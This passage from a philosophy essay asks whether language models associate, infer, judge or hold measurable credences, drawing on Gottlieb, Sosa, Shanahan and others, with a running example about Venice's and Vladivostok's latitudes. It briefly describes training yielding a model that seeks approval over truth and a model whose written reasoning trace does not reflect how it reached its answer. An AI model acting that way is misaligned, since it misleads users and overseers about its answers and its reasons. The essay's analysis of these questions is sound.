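This does not quite refute the first premise. Stoljar and Zhang could agree that a thoroughly irrational subject would be a thinker but deny that such a subject is possible. An interpretationist would have grounds for denying it, since she attributes beliefs by finding reasonable connections among them, and in this case there would be none.

Gottlieb and colleagues raise a stronger objection by pointing out that "not rational" is ambiguous. It can mean irrational, which involves reasoning badly, or arational, which involves no reasoning. A rock is arational because it has no thoughts, but a mind could also be arational if each of its thoughts led to the next purely by association. When the word "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers, she has made no inference, but she has certainly been thinking. ChatGPT might therefore think without being rational.

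### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that this is the most a language model does. Their thesis is conditional: if a model has mental states that represent the world, and moves from one to another, those moves are probably all associative. They do not infer this from the fact that a model is a neural network. A network of weighted connections can run a program that follows formal rules, and many philosophers and scientists think that the brain is a network of this kind. Their argument relies on how people can change a model's transitions, that is, its moves from one mental state to another:

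- **A1.** If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition, and rational intervention cannot, then the transition is probably associative.
- **A2.** Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a language model's transitions, and rational intervention cannot.
- So a language model's transitions are probably associative.

The word "directly" excludes cruder interference. Removing part of a person's brain might stop her from making an inference, but it could equally stop an association, so it would not show which she had been using. Gottlieb and colleagues defend A2 by going through four ways of changing what a model does.

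Developers can weaken an association a model has learned by continuing its pretraining. For example, a model trained only on the sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" would learn to follow "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then trained it on the whole of Wikipedia, where "sleep" appears many times without "furiously", the link would fade until the model wrote "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as extinction.

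They argue that fine-tuning is counterconditioning. A model that has learned from internet forums might tell users "that's a stupid question". Human raters give this reply low scores, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights until the model stops producing it. The low score has the same role as an electric shock in training a dog to stay in the yard. The comparison requires only that the score discourages the behaviour, not that the model feels anything.

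Users can also change sampling settings such as the temperature, but these do not target any particular transition, such as the link between Paris and France. Gottlieb and colleagues compare changing them to implanting electrodes that make someone think of food whenever she attempts an equation, which would reveal nothing about how she solved equations before.

Finally, users can chat with the model. Suppose a user writes that x = 1 gives y = 3, x = 2 gives y = 5 and x = 3 gives y = 7, and asks about x = 4. The model answers 9 without being retrained, which researchers call in-context learning. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and not much like association, especially if the model is applying a rule such as y = 2x + 1. A2 therefore holds only if chatting is not a rational way of changing a model's transitions.

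### Whether a conversation can supply reasons

Gottlieb and colleagues first note that a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. Suppose a model takes Baltimore to be the capital of Texas, and a user tells it that Baltimore is not in Texas. The user has supplied a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of changing one's mind. But a rational change of mind also requires a motivating reason, the consideration that actually moves someone to make the change. Health is a normative reason to eat vegetables, but it does not motivate a person who eats them only to please her parents.

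Philosophers disagree about whether motivating reasons are beliefs, propositions or facts. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that on all of these theories, a consideration can motivate someone only if she believes it. Beliefs are standing states, so a model's beliefs, if it has any, would be in its weights. Chatting does not change the weights, so the model cannot come to believe what the user tells it, and what the user tells it cannot be its reason for changing its answer.

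They also consider a less demanding proposal, that a message changes a model rationally by redirecting its attention. We can't always assess attention as rational or irrational. A gunshot, for example, draws it automatically. According to the philosopher Susanna Siegel, we can assess it only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when a recruiter infers something from a prejudice and then looks at the wrong parts of a CV. To apply this standard to a model, we would first have to know whether it makes inferences, which is the original question.

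The argument from fixed weights seems to confuse the model with the instance. During a conversation, the text grows and the internal activity it produces changes, even though the weights do not. If the thinker is the instance, or one of Chalmers's quasi-agents, it could acquire a belief that lasted until the conversation ended. A person with severe amnesia can change her mind for a reason she has just heard, even if she will forget the exchange in ten minutes. Gottlieb and colleagues acknowledge the distinction in a footnote, where they say that they will often mean the underlying model and hope that this does not affect their argument. But their claim that a new belief requires new weights depends on whether the thinker is the model or the instance.

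Gottlieb and colleagues also count judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and a judgement need not leave a lasting trace. Ben judged that he needed another route because of the email he had just read, even though the corresponding belief never became properly established. Gottlieb and colleagues could insist that nothing weaker than belief is enough, but they would then need to explain why the belief must outlast the conversation.

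Their standard for rational change is also stricter than the one used for people. The psychologists who studied implicit attitudes gave participants a new fact and observed the effect, without first having to show that the fact had become a motivating reason. Someone could test a model the same way by giving it the latitudes of the two cities, 45.4° north for Venice and 43.1° for Vladivostok. If its stated confidence rose from 85% to 99% after that single message, the change would be hard to describe as extinction or counterconditioning.

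An associationist could reply that the message provided a new cue without changing any associations. "Green" on its own may call up grass, while "green" and "Muppet" together call up Kermit. On this account, chatting changes where the model's train of thought starts, but not the transitions it then makes. That is a good reply, and an experimenter could test it by sending the same message with the two latitudes swapped. The words would be almost identical, but the evidence would now favour Vladivostok.

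Pure associations cannot easily explain such cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a thinker who merely associates "Audrey", "wronged" and "Max" has not thought that Audrey wronged Max rather than that Max wronged Audrey. Gottlieb and colleagues allow that a model might have thoughts with this kind of structure and still move between them by association, as long as the structure does not help to cause the move. But if a model's answer reliably reversed when the numbers did, even for pairs of towns that no text had compared, the structure would apparently be helping to produce the answer.

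Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that, at best, chatting with models leaves the evidence about their minds unchanged. This conclusion is weaker than A2, the claim that rational intervention cannot change a model's transitions. If we cannot tell whether chatting is a rational intervention, we cannot tell whether A2 is true.

A1 is doubtful too, because associative learning can produce thoughts that are not associations, as with the child who learned when to expect dinner. Suppose training built a formal rule into a network, so that it moved from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" whatever P and Q were about. Developers might still have no way to remove the rule except further training, and A1 would then wrongly classify it as probably associative. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that the success of modern AI supports associationism about learning, because gradual error correction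 has worked in so many domains. But he adds that this success also depends on computational architectures that go well beyond anything the classical associationists envisaged. The resemblance between pretraining and extinction is therefore good evidence about how a model acquires its transitions, but much weaker evidence about how those transitions work.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner rejects the sharp contrast between association and inference. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous, but one population has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness there treats the same giraffe as a threat on firm ground and as prey in the sand. Buckner considers this an inference, although she relies on similarities to earlier hunts that she learned by association. If he is right, a language model could associate and infer at the same time.

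Gottlieb and colleagues reply that their argument does not need a perfectly sharp distinction, as long as every actual way of directly changing a model is a form of extinction or counterconditioning. This protects A2 from Buckner's objection but makes their conclusion less interesting, because if some associations are also inferences, a "purely associative" mind might still reason about the latitude of Venice at least as well as the lioness reasons about giraffes.

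### The simulation of judgement

Other researchers have looked for evidence of association in models' behaviour. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. They gave the models the text of each homepage but no definition of reliability. They then compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news sites against explicit standards.

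The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did less well on reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini misclassified 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. They were also more likely to rate a reliable site as unreliable if it was right-leaning. When asked which words on the homepage had mattered, they often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for sites they had rated unreliable. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, and that this leads the models to rate legitimate right-leaning journalism as unreliable when it uses similar words.

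This is the study's best evidence for association, since a site's political vocabulary is not a standard of reliability. But it is not conclusive, because someone who deliberately used a site's politics as a weak clue to its accuracy would make the same mistakes. The keywords are not conclusive either, because the model generated them too, and they may not identify what produced the classification.

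Loru and colleagues also tested the models with only the web addresses. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 with the homepage to 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore classify many sites without reading them, drawing heavily on what they had learned in training. This might have been bare associations or something more like knowledge of the outlets, since a well-informed person could also classify newspapers she knew by relying on beliefs she had formed earlier.

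In a second experiment, 50 people with no training in assessing credibility each evaluated six Italian news sites. They chose five of six criteria and ranked them, browsed each site, read up to two articles and gave a verdict. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and the two sets of verdicts could be compared for 27 sites. The agents identified every unreliable site but rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable. The people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's.

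Both the people and the models put factual accuracy first. Loru and colleagues think that this probably reflects deliberation in the people and learned patterns of words in the models, but the experiment did not observe how either group arrived at its choice. The people's other choices hardly look better than the models'. The models usually ranked transparency about ownership among their top three criteria, as a professional fact-checker might, whereas people often put it last and gave more weight to tone and writing style.

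A more informative test would be to show a model one outlet's homepage under another outlet's address and check whether the homepage or the address determined its verdict. *Label Over Logic* (2026) describes a similar experiment on fallacies. People and three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the logic of comments on news headlines, some with a label saying whether a human, an AI or both had written them. The labels biased the people more than the models. This counts against the idea that people judge the content while models react to superficial cues, although a model might also ignore a label because it had few associations with bad logic.

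Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make a more general, conceptual case and report no new experiment. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose connections are learned probabilities of moving from one token to the next. On this account, an apparent conclusion is just the place where the walk stops. They compare seven stages of human judgement with their counterparts in a model. They say a model has only "forced confidence" and hallucination where a person would monitor her own errors and adjust her confidence.

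The random walk accurately describes sampling, but concluding from it that models do not judge comes close to the redescription fallacy, which Gottlieb and colleagues are careful to avoid. A model would be taking a random walk whether it compared two latitudes before answering "Venice" or matched the question to similar sentences. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that models form beliefs or represent the world at all, which is a stronger position than the associative view.

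### The 85% as an association

If the associative view is correct, features of the conversation trigger the figure "85%", and the model uses no fact about latitude as a reason for it. The figure could still indicate accuracy, as a dog's salivation indicates food. Learned associations might also lead the model to bet on Venice and to draw the right conclusions about midsummer daylight. A dispositionalist could then say the model has a credence of 0.85 without denying that association produced all of this behaviour.

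But at least two links are involved, one from the question to "Venice" and another to "85%". A follower of Hume would judge the strength of the model's belief by how strongly the question brings up "Venice". The stated figure reflects that strength only if the two vary together. If the figure depends only on the type of question, the model will say 85% whether "Venice" came up easily or was barely more likely than "Vladivostok", and the figure won't indicate even the strength of the model's own associations.

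## The view that a model can reach a judgement

Suppose a woman has always pictured Vladivostok as further north than Venice because she associates it with ice. She looks up the two latitudes and concludes that Venice is further north. She may still picture Vladivostok as further north the next time someone mentions it, but she has settled the question on the basis of the latitudes. Some philosophers think that a language model could do the same. If they are right, a stated confidence of 85% could be a judgement that the model makes when the user asks, based on the evidence it has at that point.

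### Judging, believing and accepting

Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, describes judging as "a distinctive all-or-nothing conscious mental act". Someone who judges affirms a claim, aloud or silently, while sincerely aiming to get it right. Sosa contrasts this with having confidence above some threshold, and with having stored information that guides behaviour without conscious attention, as when a person acts on autopilot. He also uses "judgement" for a disposition to perform the act, since we can say of a sleeping man that in his judgement we should take a certain course. The act is the more useful notion for a language model, because it could happen in a single conversation and leave no lasting disposition.

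Not every affirmation is a judgement. A nervous passenger who tells himself the plane is safe just to calm down is not trying to be right. Guesses are harder to exclude, because a quiz contestant who guesses does want to be right. *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* sets out Sosa's solution, which is that someone who judges aims to affirm aptly. In his book *Judgment and Agency*, an affirmation is apt if it is accurate because of the person's competence. The contestant would be happy to be right by luck, so he is only guessing. By the same standard, a model that must pick one of four options with no basis for choosing is guessing too.

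Sosa thinks that judging well also involves assessing oneself. A person considering a question can affirm, deny or suspend judgement, and to choose properly she has to estimate her risk of error. That risk depends on her skill with such questions, her condition (whether she is alert and sober, for example) and her situation, such as whether the light is good enough. She may make the estimate quickly and without noticing.

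A confidence figure could express this estimate. The model could judge that Venice lies further north, and give 85% as its estimate of how likely it is to be right about this. Or it could judge that there is an 85% chance that Venice lies further north. The 85% cannot mean that the model has judged to degree 0.85, because judging is all-or-nothing for Sosa.

Daniel Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) draws a related distinction between beliefs and opinions. The philosopher Keith Frankish explains in *if you want my opinion* (The Splintered Mind, 2007) that an opinion in Dennett's sense is a reflective personal commitment to the truth of a sentence. People often form one because somebody asks. They stop deliberating, put a vague thought into words and choose a side. Dennett held that beliefs and desires directly predict what people do, whereas opinions affect only what they say. If the 85% is an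 opinion of this kind, the user's question may have created it, and there would be little reason to expect the model's bets to match it.

Frankish, unlike Dennett, thinks that opinions can play a central part in conscious reasoning and decisions, because people have further attitudes towards them, usually without realising it. For example, someone who wants to stand by what she has said will act on it. A model might likewise use its own stated confidence of 85% as a premise when it later chooses a bet. An experimenter could check this by deleting the figure from the conversation before offering the bet. If the model's bets matched the figure only when it was left in, the opinion would be guiding the bets, and no separate credence need be involved.

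The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. For Cohen, a belief is an involuntary disposition to feel that something is true when the question comes up, and it can be weak or strong. Acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. Someone who accepts a claim also accepts whatever she can see follows from it, whereas people often fail to believe the consequences of their beliefs. A defence lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and reason carefully from that premise, while believing that he is guilty.

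The lawyer's acceptance is not a judgement in Sosa's sense, because its purpose is to help her client. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) use "accepting" more broadly and point out that assuming and imagining also involve regarding a claim as true. So a model that reasons from a claim has not necessarily judged it to be true.

### When judgement and behaviour come apart

Ben drove to the closed bridge because he had forgotten the email. Schwitzgebel also describes Kaipeng, whose case doesn't involve forgetting. The Stoics have persuaded Kaipeng that death is not bad, and he finds their arguments compelling whenever he goes over them. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not just because he expects pain. He also grieves when good people die and takes care to stay alive himself. He may be aware of all this and want to change.

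Philosophers disagree about what someone like Kaipeng believes. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say he believes what he judges, because belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls the remaining, automatic reactions "aliefs". David Hunter would say Kaipeng believes death is bad but is alienated from that belief. According to Darrell Rowbottom, such people change their minds with the setting, so Kaipeng would believe one thing in his study and another in battle. Schwitzgebel regards him as an in-between case.

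Schwitzgebel also thinks that Gendler draws too sharp a line between responding to evidence and reacting out of habit. Someone who learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud", not "lots of love", will start to react differently to text messages, sometimes straight away. But considered judgements can change very slowly when they are part of a person's politics. This complicates the test for association that Gottlieb and colleagues propose, since a quick response to new information may not distinguish a judgement from a well-tuned habit.

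But the disagreement is about Kaipeng's belief, and everyone can accept that he sincerely judges that death is not bad. Similarly, a model could still have reached a verdict even if its bets did not match its stated 85%.

### Three accounts of inference

A judgement about the two cities would normally depend on an inference. Philosophers disagree about what makes a step in thought an inference, and Gottlieb and colleagues discuss three accounts.

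The philosopher Paul Boghossian thinks a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion. If she concludes from last night's rain that the ground is wet, she has to treat the rain as a reason for thinking so. Boghossian thinks she can do this without thinking about her own thoughts, but it is still something she does, which is why we can hold her responsible for reasoning badly. If this taking were just another premise, she would also have to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on without end, a regress that Lewis Carroll made famous.

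A model would meet Boghossian's condition if it answered "Venice" because it took 45.4 and 43.1 to support that answer. An experimenter could look for signs of this by telling the model that the two figures are actually longitudes. The first figure would still be larger, but it would no longer be a reason to answer "Venice", so a model that had treated it as a reason should stop relying on it.

Passing this test would not satisfy everyone. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that when we see, our early visual system makes inferences that we do not make ourselves. Perhaps some process inside a model could likewise work out the answer without the model itself taking one thing to support another. Millière and Buckner add that on demanding accounts like Boghossian's, reasoning means revising one's attitudes, so a model without beliefs or intentions could not reason.

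Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum have a less demanding account. What they call a bare inferential transition can be fast and unconscious, and it requires no act of taking. It has to meet three conditions:

- the mental states on either side of the move have parts arranged in a language-like structure;
- a rule built into the system applies to those states because of their structure, whatever they are about;
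- no other factor intervenes to produce the move.

One such rule goes from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G". Saying that the rule is built into a system means that, if the system made no errors, every transition within the rule's scope would follow it. A system could therefore have the rule and often break it, or produce all the right answers without having it, so counting a model's correct answers about latitude would not show whether it has the rule.

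Researchers have had to look inside networks to make progress on this. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simple programs. Each program contained a chain of variables, each set equal to the next, that ended in a value. Early in training, the network relied on shortcuts tied to particular content. Later it developed a general mechanism for tracing the chain step by step, whatever the variables and values. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the network's internal activity. So a network can learn a procedure that doesn't depend on content, although it is unclear whether its internal states are language-like enough for a bare inferential transition.

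The evidence about models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. Millière and Buckner cite work by Kim and colleagues, who found a mechanism for solving syllogisms that worked whatever the syllogism was about. But what the model had learned about the world could override this mechanism when it conflicted with the conclusion. People, similarly, are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they find its conclusion believable. Gottlieb and colleagues cite opposing research suggesting that transformers do not really use variables and have only a limited ability to recombine familiar parts. The experiment with programs shows what this kind of network can learn under favourable conditions, but not that a chatbot compares latitudes in the same way.

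Cameron Buckner's account is the easiest to satisfy, because it treats inference as categorising a new case by its similarity to earlier ones. His lioness can also make a poor inference. Suppose a storm covers the ground with a layer of sand slightly too thin to trap a giraffe. She would not notice this, so she would classify the giraffe as safe prey, attack and get kicked.

A model could infer in this way by noticing that the question about Venice resembles one about Rome and New York, where the city with colder winters is further south. Millière and Buckner say that the model would have to use a procedure that generalises rather than repeat a memorised answer. Many models probably do this some of the time, but it may not amount to judgement as Sosa describes it. He distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which can be excellent and needs no reflection, from reflective knowledge, which comes from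 weighing reasons and assessing one's own reliability. The lioness has animal knowledge. A model that answered "Venice" by analogy might also have only animal knowledge until someone asked how sure it was, which might prompt it to assess its own reliability.

### Confidence as a fresh verdict

The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. You do not search your mind for a belief. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief. Richard Moran argues that it reflects our ability to make up our minds. He contrasts it with how a patient might learn about herself in therapy, where evidence may convince her that she has a belief she cannot endorse when she considers the matter herself.

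Questions about confidence are transparent in much the same way. A traveller who has to say how sure she is about Venice will think about the two cities, but she may also remember that she often gets geography questions wrong. Her record is a fact about her, of the kind Sosa's self-assessment relies on. Still, she is using it as further evidence about whether her answer is right, rather than looking up a number that was already in her head.

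Suppose a model's internal activity at first favours Venice only slightly, as a credence of 0.6 would. The model then writes down the two latitudes, notices that they are more than two degrees apart, allows for the chance that it has misremembered one, and states a confidence of 85%. It reached that figure by weighing these considerations, so the figure did not exist beforehand. An experimenter who had measured the 0.6 would find a discrepancy, but the 85% would not be a false report, because the model was not reporting its earlier state. The 85% would be insincere if the model had actually reached a different verdict, and mistaken if the considerations did not support it.

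Sosa's theory implies that such verdicts should sometimes depart from a person's stored beliefs. In a courtroom or a laboratory, the fact that she already believes something is one reason among others, and it does not automatically outweigh them. Sosa imagines someone who correctly remembers that she was mistreated at noon on a certain day in childhood. Years later, she learns that memories of this kind are much less reliable than people suppose. Her own memory is excellent, but she cannot establish this, and Sosa thinks she should go by the reasons she now has.

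A language model is in her position with almost everything it learned in training. It may have stored the latitude of Venice very reliably, yet be unable to say where the figure came from. If a user pointed out that models sometimes invent such figures, the model might reasonably reduce its confidence from 85% to 70%. But if the figures it retrieves this way are nearly always right, the reduction could make its calibration worse, even though it was a sensible response to the reasons available.

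Treating a model's reports as fresh verdicts explains a change from 60% to 85% only if the model took something into account between the two reports. Suppose a model gives 85% in one conversation and 60% in another, with the same question and information. Both figures might be fresh verdicts, but a judge who responds to reasons should usually reach similar verdicts when the reasons are the same. If only random sampling caused the difference, at least one of the figures did not depend on reasons in the right way.

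### The case for models

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a bold version of the view that models can judge. They start from users' observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers it. As Millière and Buckner summarise the rest of the argument, we reliably recognise when people are answering questions, so we have some initial justification for trusting that recognition with models too. An answer only makes sense as an action if beliefs and intentions lie behind it, so anyone who grants that ChatGPT answers should grant that it has those too.

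Cappelen and Dever also argue that ChatGPT aims at truth, against critics who think it lacks the concept of truth. If it does aim at truth, then when it answers that Venice lies further north, it is affirming this in order to get it right, which is most of what Sosa means by judging.

Much of Cappelen and Dever's book criticises arguments on the other side. One of these, which is close to the redescription fallacy, concludes that a language model is just autocomplete because it is autocomplete. This does not follow, any more than Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player. Critics also point to models' strange mistakes. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody doubts that children have minds, even though children make things up, give irrelevant answers and burst into tears on the advice of imaginary friends.

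These replies are fair, but the starting point is still open to challenge. People say that a cash machine "asks" for a PIN without concluding that it wants to know the number. Cappelen and Dever deny that people are speaking loosely or pretending when they say that ChatGPT answers questions, and they may be right about what people mean. But we learned to recognise answers by talking to other people, who can seldom reply sensibly to a question without understanding it. Taking a sensible reply as a sign of understanding could easily mislead us about a system that learned from a vast number of human replies.

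Post-training may better support the claim about truth. Hofweber and colleagues think it can make truth the standard for a model's internal states. Millière and Buckner report a similar argument by Mollo and Millière, that training on human preferences selects some of these states because they help the model give factually accurate answers. But raters also reward answers that merely sound right, so the same training could produce a model that aims at approval rather than truth. The two aims conflict when, for example, a user wrongly insists that Vladivostok lies further north.

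Early experiments by Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson show how a model might get from repeating what it has read to something more like judgement. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* summarises the two papers, which date from around the time of ChatGPT's release. Betz and Richardson wanted to know why language models contradicted themselves so often. They suggested that a newly trained model picks up its views merely by being exposed to its training texts, and has had no chance to examine them. Its views may therefore contradict each other even if every author in the training data is consistent.

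Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma. In the following example, three authors write about the two cities, and the model adopts the most common answer.

| | Venice is above 44° north | Vladivostok is below 44° north | Both claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority view across a set of texts can be inconsistent even when each writer is consistent. Betz and Richardson found that their models formed their first views by aggregating the training texts, and that this kind of inconsistency could explain the models' contradictions. They call these first views judgements, although a tendency to repeat the most common answer is closer to a learned disposition.

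Betz and Richardson then had the models write down their views and what followed from them, and trained the models on the resulting text. They compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting one's views until they fit together. The training substantially reduced the inconsistencies without removing them all. In the second paper, which used credences instead of yes-or-no beliefs, they gave the models a new piece of evidence. A model updated its other credences rationally only when it trained on its own inferences.

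These results bear on the argument that models only associate. Betz and Richardson's method was further training on text, which Gottlieb and colleagues regard as extinction. But the models had written the text by drawing conclusions from their own views, so what they learned depended on what they had inferred. An associationist could reply that each conclusion was only an associative step. A model could also end up with a coherent but false set of views, in which Vladivostok lies further north. Current models can also work out the consequences of a view in a reasoning trace, without retraining, although the result may not outlast the conversation.

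### Traces, answerability and consciousness

A trace sets out considerations and then a conclusion, but the conclusion may not depend on those considerations, so the trace is not direct evidence of judgement. Millière and Buckner compare a model with a mathematician writing out a proof, where each line is a key part of what she uses to produce the next. They report that this need not hold for a model, and that researchers have improved some models' performance by training them on invalid or nonsensical traces. For example, a model could settle on "Venice" before writing anything, then add two latitudes that had no influence on its choice.

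One reply is that a model can reason without writing its reasoning down. Bare inferential transitions can be unconscious, and psychologists have found that people, too, are often wrong about what led them to a judgement. The model might have compared the latitudes internally before it wrote the trace. Traces also probably contribute to some answers, since models can solve some problems only by writing one. Both points make it more plausible that models judge. But if the model reasoned internally, a user cannot learn why it said 85% by reading what it wrote.

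Another worry is that a judgement needs someone to answer for it. For Boghossian, a person who infers is responsible for how well she infers, and an opinion in Dennett's sense is a commitment, which seems to require somebody who can keep it. The instance that said 85% ends with the conversation. If the user returns the next day to object that Vladivostok is further north, another instance will reply, perhaps with no record of what the first one said.

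A jury disbands after giving its verdict but has still reached one, so the end of a conversation does not by itself show that the model reached no judgement. While the conversation lasts, a user can ask the model for its reasons, object to them and see whether it withdraws the figure it gave. This could satisfy someone who takes answerability to mean openness to criticism, but not someone who takes it to mean bearing the consequences, since jurors go on living with what they decided. The persona and the weights outlast the instance, but it would be odd to hold either responsible for a figure that came from one conversation and that the next might contradict.

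Finally, Sosa describes judging as a conscious act, so if language models are not conscious, they do not judge in his sense. But Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious, and Sosa also attributes much to subconscious processes. He points out that a driver absorbed in conversation brakes intentionally at a red light without being aware of it, and allows that people can assess their risk of error in the same way. Schwitzgebel introduced belief* by leaving consciousness out of belief, and one could similarly define judgement* as an affirmation that aims at truth and depends on the reasons available at the time. A model that reached 85% by judgement* might have no experience of being convinced. Its figure would still change with the evidence about the two cities as a conscious judge's would, so an experiment that varied the evidence could not distinguish judgement*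 from conscious judgement.

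## The view that the reports express no belief, or none that can be measured

Anyone who takes a model's stated 85% as its degree of belief assumes that the words mean something, that a model can have beliefs, and that researchers can measure how strong those beliefs are. Sceptics have attacked each assumption, often together, but their arguments are independent. A model might have beliefs even if its words meant nothing, just as a dog may believe that its dinner is in the kitchen without being able to say so. It might also have beliefs whose strength researchers cannot measure.

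### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have intentions of the right kind.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for the first premise starts from ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, although her listeners would naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. Her intention therefore seems to determine what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language, because sounds and marks have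 no meaning of their own, and something has to determine which conventions a speaker is using. The intention can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's thought about a mammal explains why she said "bat".

"Venice" is also ambiguous. It can mean the Italian city or a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, which is at about 34° north, well south of Vladivostok. If nothing about the model determines which one its answer is about, the answer is neither true nor false, and there is no claim for the model to be 85% sure of.

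In support of the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model encodes "bat" the same way whatever the word refers to. They also argue, much as Stoljar and Zhang do, that any implicit beliefs a model acquired in training would be about which tokens follow which. The same kind of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, and they doubt that a model can register that its inputs are language.

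The point about encoding is weak, because the initial code is only the start of the processing. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a model updates its representation of each token, layer by layer, using the tokens before it. Given "Michael Jordan plays", it combines the two names into a representation of one man and retrieves the fact that he plays basketball. A question that mentions Vladivostok could similarly lead a model to represent the Italian Venice. If that representation then caused the answer, it would do much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that any set of internal codes has infinitely many possible interpretations. The same is true of any pattern of firing neurons, so they would have to explain what singles out the right interpretation in Sita's brain and is missing from the model.

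Other philosophers reply that a word's reference can depend on facts outside the speaker's mind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she says something false about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model likewise got "Venice" from people who use it for the city. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Their point holds for the aardvark's owner, but a model that goes on to mention canals and gondolas is using "Venice" as others do, and it is hard to say what Lucy has that the model lacks.

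Even if the argument succeeds, the 85% figure could still be useful. Suppose an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Sita's sentence. A passer-by will read it automatically, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning", and think that people can gain knowledge by giving ersatz meaning to a model's outputs. A user could therefore treat "85%" as a forecast and check how often such forecasts come true, although the model could not have been sincere or insincere in giving that figure.

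### Belief and a shared world

Shanahan (2024), in *Talking about Large Language Models*, raises a different doubt. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Bob knows that Alice is asking and wants to tell her something. He could also check his answer by looking at a map, asking an expert or arguing the matter out, so it can be judged by agreed standards outside himself.

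The model inside BOT answers the question about Rwanda by predicting likely words, just as it continues "Twinkle, twinkle", although only the Rwanda answer states a fact about the world. Shanahan allows that the model encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks an encyclopedia literally believes what is printed in it. BOT as a whole is a better candidate for having beliefs, but it has no way to check its words against the world. On his account, a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them using evidence from that world.

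In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says his argument was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He rejects many readers' conclusion that language models are "just" next-token predictors and could never have beliefs. He says the word originally applied to creatures that find things out and act differently as a result. For example, someone who wonders whether a pot is full of water can go over and look. The word becomes more appropriate as developers give a system vision, web access, the ability to run programs and perhaps a body.

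Many current assistants have some of these abilities, so they are better candidates than BOT. A model that said 85%, looked up the coordinates of both cities and then said 99% would have done something like looking into the pot. By this standard, there would be less reason to say that the same model without web access believes anything about Venice, even if it produced the same 85% by the same internal process. That seems odd, since a prisoner with no maps can still have beliefs about geography. Shanahan could reply that the prisoner learned to talk among other people, in a world they could all inspect. He urges caution even about a robot controlled by a language model, which would still have learned its language from text.

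He finds it harder to rule out that models reason than that they have beliefs. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can check that inference without observing a squirgle. A model might therefore make the inferences that a judgement about Venice requires without having a belief about Venice in the full sense.

### Credences that the methods may miss

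Keeling and Street are more open to the idea that models have credences but doubt that researchers can measure them. They make a semantic claim about what researchers mean, a metaphysical claim about whether credences exist in models, and an epistemic claim about whether current methods detect them.

The semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They attribute confidence about who directed a film, not only about which word comes next, which suggests that they aren't using "confidence" as shorthand for token probabilities. Many of them also say that they want models to be honest about their own confidence. This presupposes that models have some confidence, so these researchers seem to mean more than that the figure is a useful warning, whatever lies behind it.

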